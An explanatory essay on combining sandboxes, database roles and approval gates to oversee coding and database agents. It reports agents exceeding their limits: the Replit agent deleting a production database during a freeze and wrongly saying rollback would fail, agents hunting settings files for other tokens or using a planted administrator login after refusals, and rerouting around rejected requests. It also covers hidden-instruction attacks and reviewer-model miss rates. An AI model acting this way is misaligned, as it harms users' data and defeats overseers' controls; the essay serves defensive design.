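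*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a second agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests, and Codex often finds another way after a rejection. If it did so after half of rejections, one request in 200 would reach a person, which fits the reported figure.

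Codex's standard mode has the same sandbox, so if OpenAI compared against that mode, the reduction comes from the reviewing agent alone. OpenAI adds that most actions run in the sandbox without any approval. The sandbox itself accounts for that, but OpenAI's summary doesn't include a figure for it.

Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode include at least one interruption, and that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show how much prompts fell, because the first counts chats and the second counts actions. A chat with 50 commands and one prompt counts as interrupted, although 98% of its commands ran without a prompt. The second figure also comes from only some customers, whose rules may have been unusually strict.

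Fewer permission prompts can make people safer if they would otherwise turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts.

### Where the parallel fails

PostgreSQL cancels a whole transaction if one statement in it fails, but a shell has no equivalent. Suppose the agent writes a script to rename 200 product photographs, and the 120th is in a folder the sandbox protects. The kernel blocks that one change, but the first 119 photographs keep their new names. Unless the script stops at the first error, it goes on to rename the remaining 80.

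Version control is a partial substitute. OpenAI advises committing often, which means saving a version of the project that the developer can return to. But version control restores only the files it tracks, and only as they were at the last commit. It can't recall an email or restore a deleted row in the shop's database.

A shell command can also affect many systems at once. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agents went beyond what the user intended. One agent deleted branches from a remote code repository, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. A sandbox without network access would presumably have stopped all three. But once the developer allows a connection for legitimate work, the kernel can't distinguish a harmless request from a deletion on the other machine,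 so the repository's server and the database have to enforce their own limits.

Their limits depend on which login the agent uses. In the shop's original setup, the MCP server held the login and the agent could act only as `shop_agent`. A shell normally runs under the developer's own account, where saved passwords and tokens may be readable. If one of the developer's files contains the database owner's password, the coding agent can connect as the owner and bypass the restrictions on `shop_agent`. Another case adapted from Anthropic's log began with the agent searching settings files for other tokens it could use after a login failed.

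The developer can prevent this by running the agent in an account or container that holds only the logins its task needs. The cloud version of Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. The setup stage can still use them to install what the project needs, but the commands the model writes later can't use them.

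## How to divide oversight between the two layers

A separate account can keep a coding agent away from the database owner's password, but it can't stop the agent from misusing the rights it has. Suppose the shop now lets its agent mark orders as shipped. A dispatch clerk asks it to mark order 1042, and the agent instead marks order 1024, which is packed but still on the shelf. Neither layer would catch the mistake. The role permits the update, and a text check that allows status changes would also accept it because the statement is well formed.

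### What Replit's agent was allowed to do

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had been testing the agent on the project. He later recovered the data, although the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work.

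The agent could delete production data while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database". Fortune doesn't list the agent's exact privileges, but deleting data requires write access, which the freeze evidently hadn't removed. After the deletion, Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases.

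An agent doesn't need write access to production during a freeze, so the owner could have enforced this freeze by removing that access. The incident is therefore a better argument for tighter permissions than for more review. The shop's problem is harder because its agent has to change order statuses every day.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how much a restricted role helps when an agent needs write access. They gave small language models tasks in a synthetic shop database, some with hazards such as a vague request to clean up or an instruction hidden in a support note. The restricted roles followed the database makers' advice where it existed. On PostgreSQL, the role let an agent delete rows but not drop tables.

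On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the restricted roles left the loss of original rows almost unchanged. They mainly stopped agents from dropping a backup copy of the orders table. Between a third and a little over half of the lost original rows came from deletions that the hidden instruction called for and the role permitted. Larger models might make fewer such mistakes. The researchers added this comparison after seeing their first results.

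Backups did better in a separate test, in which scripts applied 22 kinds of mistake to four relational databases. The makers' minimum backup setup restored every protected row that was lost.

### Two ways to divide the work

One way to divide oversight is to rely on the database or sandbox to guarantee the limits, and to use the text check in front of it only to save time and explain refusals. Mistakes in the text check then do little harm. AWS's advice for its database servers is close to this, because it treats the text check as a best effort and the user's permissions as the boundary.

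One way to divide oversight is to send every consequential action through a gate, where a person or a model judges whether anyone wanted it. One reason for the gate is that a sandbox boundary can't determine an action's purpose. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) points out that an agent that sends out a customer database over a permitted connection never leaves its sandbox.

People who favour the boundary can reply that a gate often can't identify the purpose either. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) has 142 pairs of tasks, with the agent authorized to act in one version and not in the other. In 140 pairs, the starting text is identical in both versions. A fixed classifier that reads only that text must give the same answer to both versions in those pairs, so it can get at most 2 of the 142 pairs right. People who favour the boundary can also tighten it with a row policy or a fixed tool, which can rule out most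 unwanted changes, and a tested backup can reverse many of the rest.

Supporters of the gate reply that it can go beyond the text and look up who made the request and what that person may do. Tightening the boundary also can't prevent every error, because a role that can mark the right order as shipped can usually mark a wrong one too. A backup can restore the order's status, but it can't recall the email telling the customer that a parcel was on its way.

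Both sides have a point, and the choice depends partly on how well the judges at the gate perform.

### How people perform at the gate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They aren't necessarily careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

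The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode let through only 6 of the commands that the testers rejected, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own data is at risk. Anthropic also sells auto mode, which did better than the testers, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

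Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. An organization that wants careful review should ask for approval rarely, and for a whole piece of work instead of each step.

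### How models perform at the gate

In Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because the sample of real actions was so small, the true rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

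It is hard to judge whether a user has consented to an action when nobody has stated the limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests left out a limit. For example, one asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own. The products' reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

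For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule the action broke. The researchers then added the permitted environment, owner and software component to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
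| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ from those in the first run because the reviewers didn't always repeat their decisions. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they did the tasks again with the statements included.

The benchmark deliberately contains vague requests, and the added statements came from its answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real instructions would help less. Some errors remained even after the rules were clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

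These results are weaker evidence for the gate than they seem, because a database often stores an order's owner or branch, and a row policy could use that to enforce a similar limit without relying on a model's judgment. The gate is most useful for rules that depend on information the database doesn't store, such as what the clerk asked for.

### Two designs with several layers

AgentTrust applies 170 fixed rules to an action and allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or holds it for review. It can also use a language model to check anything the rules didn't block. If AgentTrust can't reach the model, it holds the action instead of allowing it. The table gives results on 300 test actions.

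| Method | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 text patterns | 88.4% | 0% | Under 0.1 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules and a model | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1.5 s |

The model catches most of what the rules miss but flags about four times as many harmless actions. Yang recommends using both for production data and the rules alone for interactive work, where each refusal annoys a developer. Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, so the rules may do worse on actions from other sources. Results on a second set of 630 actions don't rule this out, because Yang added rules after seeing which of those actions the system had missed.

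AgentKernel, which Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe, combines a gate with a boundary. It handles a tool call in four steps:

1. Fixed rules check the call against the agent's permissions.
2. If the rules can't settle the matter, a model judges whether the call fits the user's goal, and may ask a person.
3. The operating system's kernel limits the files and network addresses that the tool and its child processes can reach, using a list made for that call.
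4. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares a record of what ran with the agent's stated plan.

The design covers both weaknesses in the argument above. The kernel's limits still apply if the model is wrong, and the model can assess purpose, which the kernel can't. But Zou and colleagues have yet to test AgentKernel's security and speed under realistic conditions. They also treat a poor decision that obeys every policy as a reliability problem outside their guarantees. Marking order 1024 instead of 1042 is one such decision, though the second step might catch it.

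### Showing the reviewer what would change

A reviewer who sees only `SELECT name, stock FROM stock_report()` can't tell that running it marks 14 products for reordering. Several designs therefore run or analyse the action first and show the reviewer its effect for approval.

A dry run, such as BigQuery's, is the easiest way to preview an action. It can show that a query would write to the wrong table, but it doesn't list the rows that would change.

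A reviewer can see more with a database *branch*. In *Git4Data* (2026), the agent works on a table cloned from a snapshot, and a command then lists the differences between the clone and the original. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a data platform that sends each run's writes to a branch and merges them into production in a single step. Tests and review can happen before the merge, and writes from a run that fails halfway never reach production.

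A third method uses an uncommitted transaction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch and illustrate it with an agent that marks an invoice as paid. In the shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The shop's application, and not the agent, states the approved change: one update to `orders` and nothing else.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the agent's role could cause a lasting change.
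3. It runs the agent's statement in a transaction and leaves the transaction open.
4. Audit records show the update, and also a new row in a table of customer notifications. A *trigger*, a function that the database runs automatically when a row changes, has added it.
5. The changes don't match the approved one, so EffectMatch rolls back both. It records the rejection so that later steps don't treat the order as shipped.

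In this PostgreSQL example, EffectMatch compares the type of operation, the table and the number of writes, so an update to order 1024 would match an approval for order 1042. The shop would need the stricter setting, which also compares the rows and their new values.

On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct run and stopped every incorrect commit tested. The comparison is automatic, so these results don't show whether people make better decisions when they see effects instead of text. That seems likely, but a clerk who approves 97% of commands might approve change lists at the same rate.

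*Cordon* (2026) holds actions that a rollback can't undo, such as sending an email, until the whole transaction has passed its checks. Once the email has gone out, only auditing and compensation are possible.

An approval can also go out of date. While a manager reviews a list of 60 orders, a customer may cancel one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) includes a PostgreSQL test in which a program had to delete an item only if no other record referred to it. Checking only the item's own row led to an unsafe deletion every time another record referred to the item. Adding a check for references worked when the reference was already in the database, but failed every time another transaction was still adding it. Only a check that coordinated with the other transaction prevented both errors, and it raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

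*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes approval part of the boundary. A separate program, never the agent, holds the login for the irreversible action. It acts only if a stored approval matches the exact item, the policy version and the steps that led to the action. Any later change to the item invalidates the approval. The evidence so far comes from synthetic plans and replayed records of past work. The guarantee fails if the agent can find the login elsewhere.

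### Dividing the work for the shop's agent

The shop can apply this advice by having the database enforce every rule it has the facts for. The gate then handles only the rules that depend on who asked and what they wanted.

Free-form queries keep running under `shop_agent`, which can only read. Status changes use a second login, `dispatch_agent`, which can't write to any table directly but can call `mark_shipped`. That function changes one order, and only from "packed" to "shipped". `dispatch_agent` can't default to read-only transactions, because the function has to write. Even if every check in the MCP server fails, PostgreSQL will block both logins from changing a price, deleting an order or setting any other status, as long as the owner has also blocked their access to other functions that run with their owner's privileges.

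Larger changes need a third login, held by a small approval program rather than the agent's MCP server. Only that login can call the function that marks several orders at once.

For free-form queries, the MCP server accepts only a single SELECT statement that uses listed functions, and it gives a reason when it refuses a query. For `mark_shipped`, it compares the order number with the clerk's own message. If the clerk typed 1042 and the agent sends 1024, or takes a number from a customer's note, the server holds the call. It also counts calls, so the agent can't get around the approval program by marking 60 orders one at a time.

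The clerk sees held calls and batches as a list of orders with their old and new statuses. A single order that the clerk named needs no prompt, because the clerk has just asked for the change. If the shop handles 200 orders a day and staff name most of them, the clerk might see five requests a day instead of 200, and is more likely to read them. When the clerk approves a batch, the function rechecks every order as it makes the change.

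The table shows the result for six actions.

| Action | Check before it runs | Database | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock of mugs | Admits | Allows | Not asked |
| Mark a packed order that the clerk named | Admits | Allows | Not asked |
| Mark a packed order that the clerk didn't name | Holds | Would allow | Decides |
| Mark 60 orders at once | Holds | Allows only the approval program | Decides |
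| Mark an order that isn't packed | Admits if the clerk named it | Refuses | Gets the reason |
| Change a price | Refuses | Would refuse | Not asked |

The third row shows the permitted but unwanted action, and only the gate stops it. Nothing in the table stops a clerk who types the wrong number. The shop can limit the effect of that mistake by waiting ten minutes before it sends the shipping email. A hosting company made a similar change in 2026, after a coding agent deleted a customer's production database. According to Kaya and colleagues, the company now delays such deletions.

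For each action, the shop should log the clerk's request, the agent's call, the check's decision and the rule behind it, the login, the database's response, and the old and new status. For an approval, it should also log the list the clerk saw. The MCP server and the database should write these entries somewhere the agent can't change, because the agent's own report isn't reliable enough. Kaya and colleagues found no usable report from the agent in at least 20% of the damaging trials, usually because the agent had reached its turn limit before writing one.

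If the shop uses a model as a reviewer, the log should also separate refusals from failures to decide. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small model for a structured review of 160 requests. In each of three runs, 117 to 124 of the reviews contained no usable decision. Each of these failures blocked the request, so counting only blocked actions would have made the reviewer look strict when it had usually failed to decide.

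### When the layers disagree

An action shouldn't run if either layer refuses it. This rule rarely blocks legitimate work when the lower layer is a database role, because a role with the right privileges allows everything the job needs. Stacking fallible judges blocks more legitimate work. In another test by Jing and colleagues, a model reviewed 1,215 access requests and approved 757 of the 767 lawful ones, plus one it should have refused. A second model caught that error but vetoed 171 lawful requests.

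When the check refuses a request that the role would allow, the database never receives it. The owner should review these refusals from time to time. Some will be harmless requests that the check should allow. Others will show that the role has a privilege nobody uses, which the owner can remove.

A refusal by the database after the check has approved is more informative. It can have at least three causes:

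- **The check lacked a fact.** The clerk named order 1042, but nobody had packed it. `mark_shipped` returns an error that says so, the agent passes it on, and nobody needs to investigate.
- **The permissions are wrong.** Someone removed a privilege that the job needs, perhaps during an upgrade, and ordinary work has stopped.
- **The check misread the action.** It admitted a query as a read, and PostgreSQL then reported that the role may not write to `products`.

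The last cause deserves the most attention. The same query would have changed data under a broader role, as happened with several of the published flaws in text checks. The refusal lets the owner find the gap in the text check before it does any damage. It may also be the only sign that a planted instruction has reached the agent.

*AC4A* (2026), a design for agent permissions, treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work, because agents try things to find out what they may do. This makes sense when nothing screens requests before they reach the permission system. In the shop, though, the check should already have stopped most requests that the role doesn't permit, so unexpected permission errors from the database should be rare enough for someone to read each one.

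What an agent does after a refusal also matters. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's login in one of the database's tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted roles (0.6%), an agent read this login and used it, which let it escape its role's limits. Most of these cases came after the database had refused something.

Claude Code hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The shop can be stricter because it expects few of these errors. After one unexplained permission error, the MCP server could block the agent's status changes until someone has read the log, while still allowing its ordinary reads. The server should never retry the action under a more powerful login. If the check was wrong, the owner should correct it and add the query to the shop's test script. The owner should widen the role only if the job needs the privilege.
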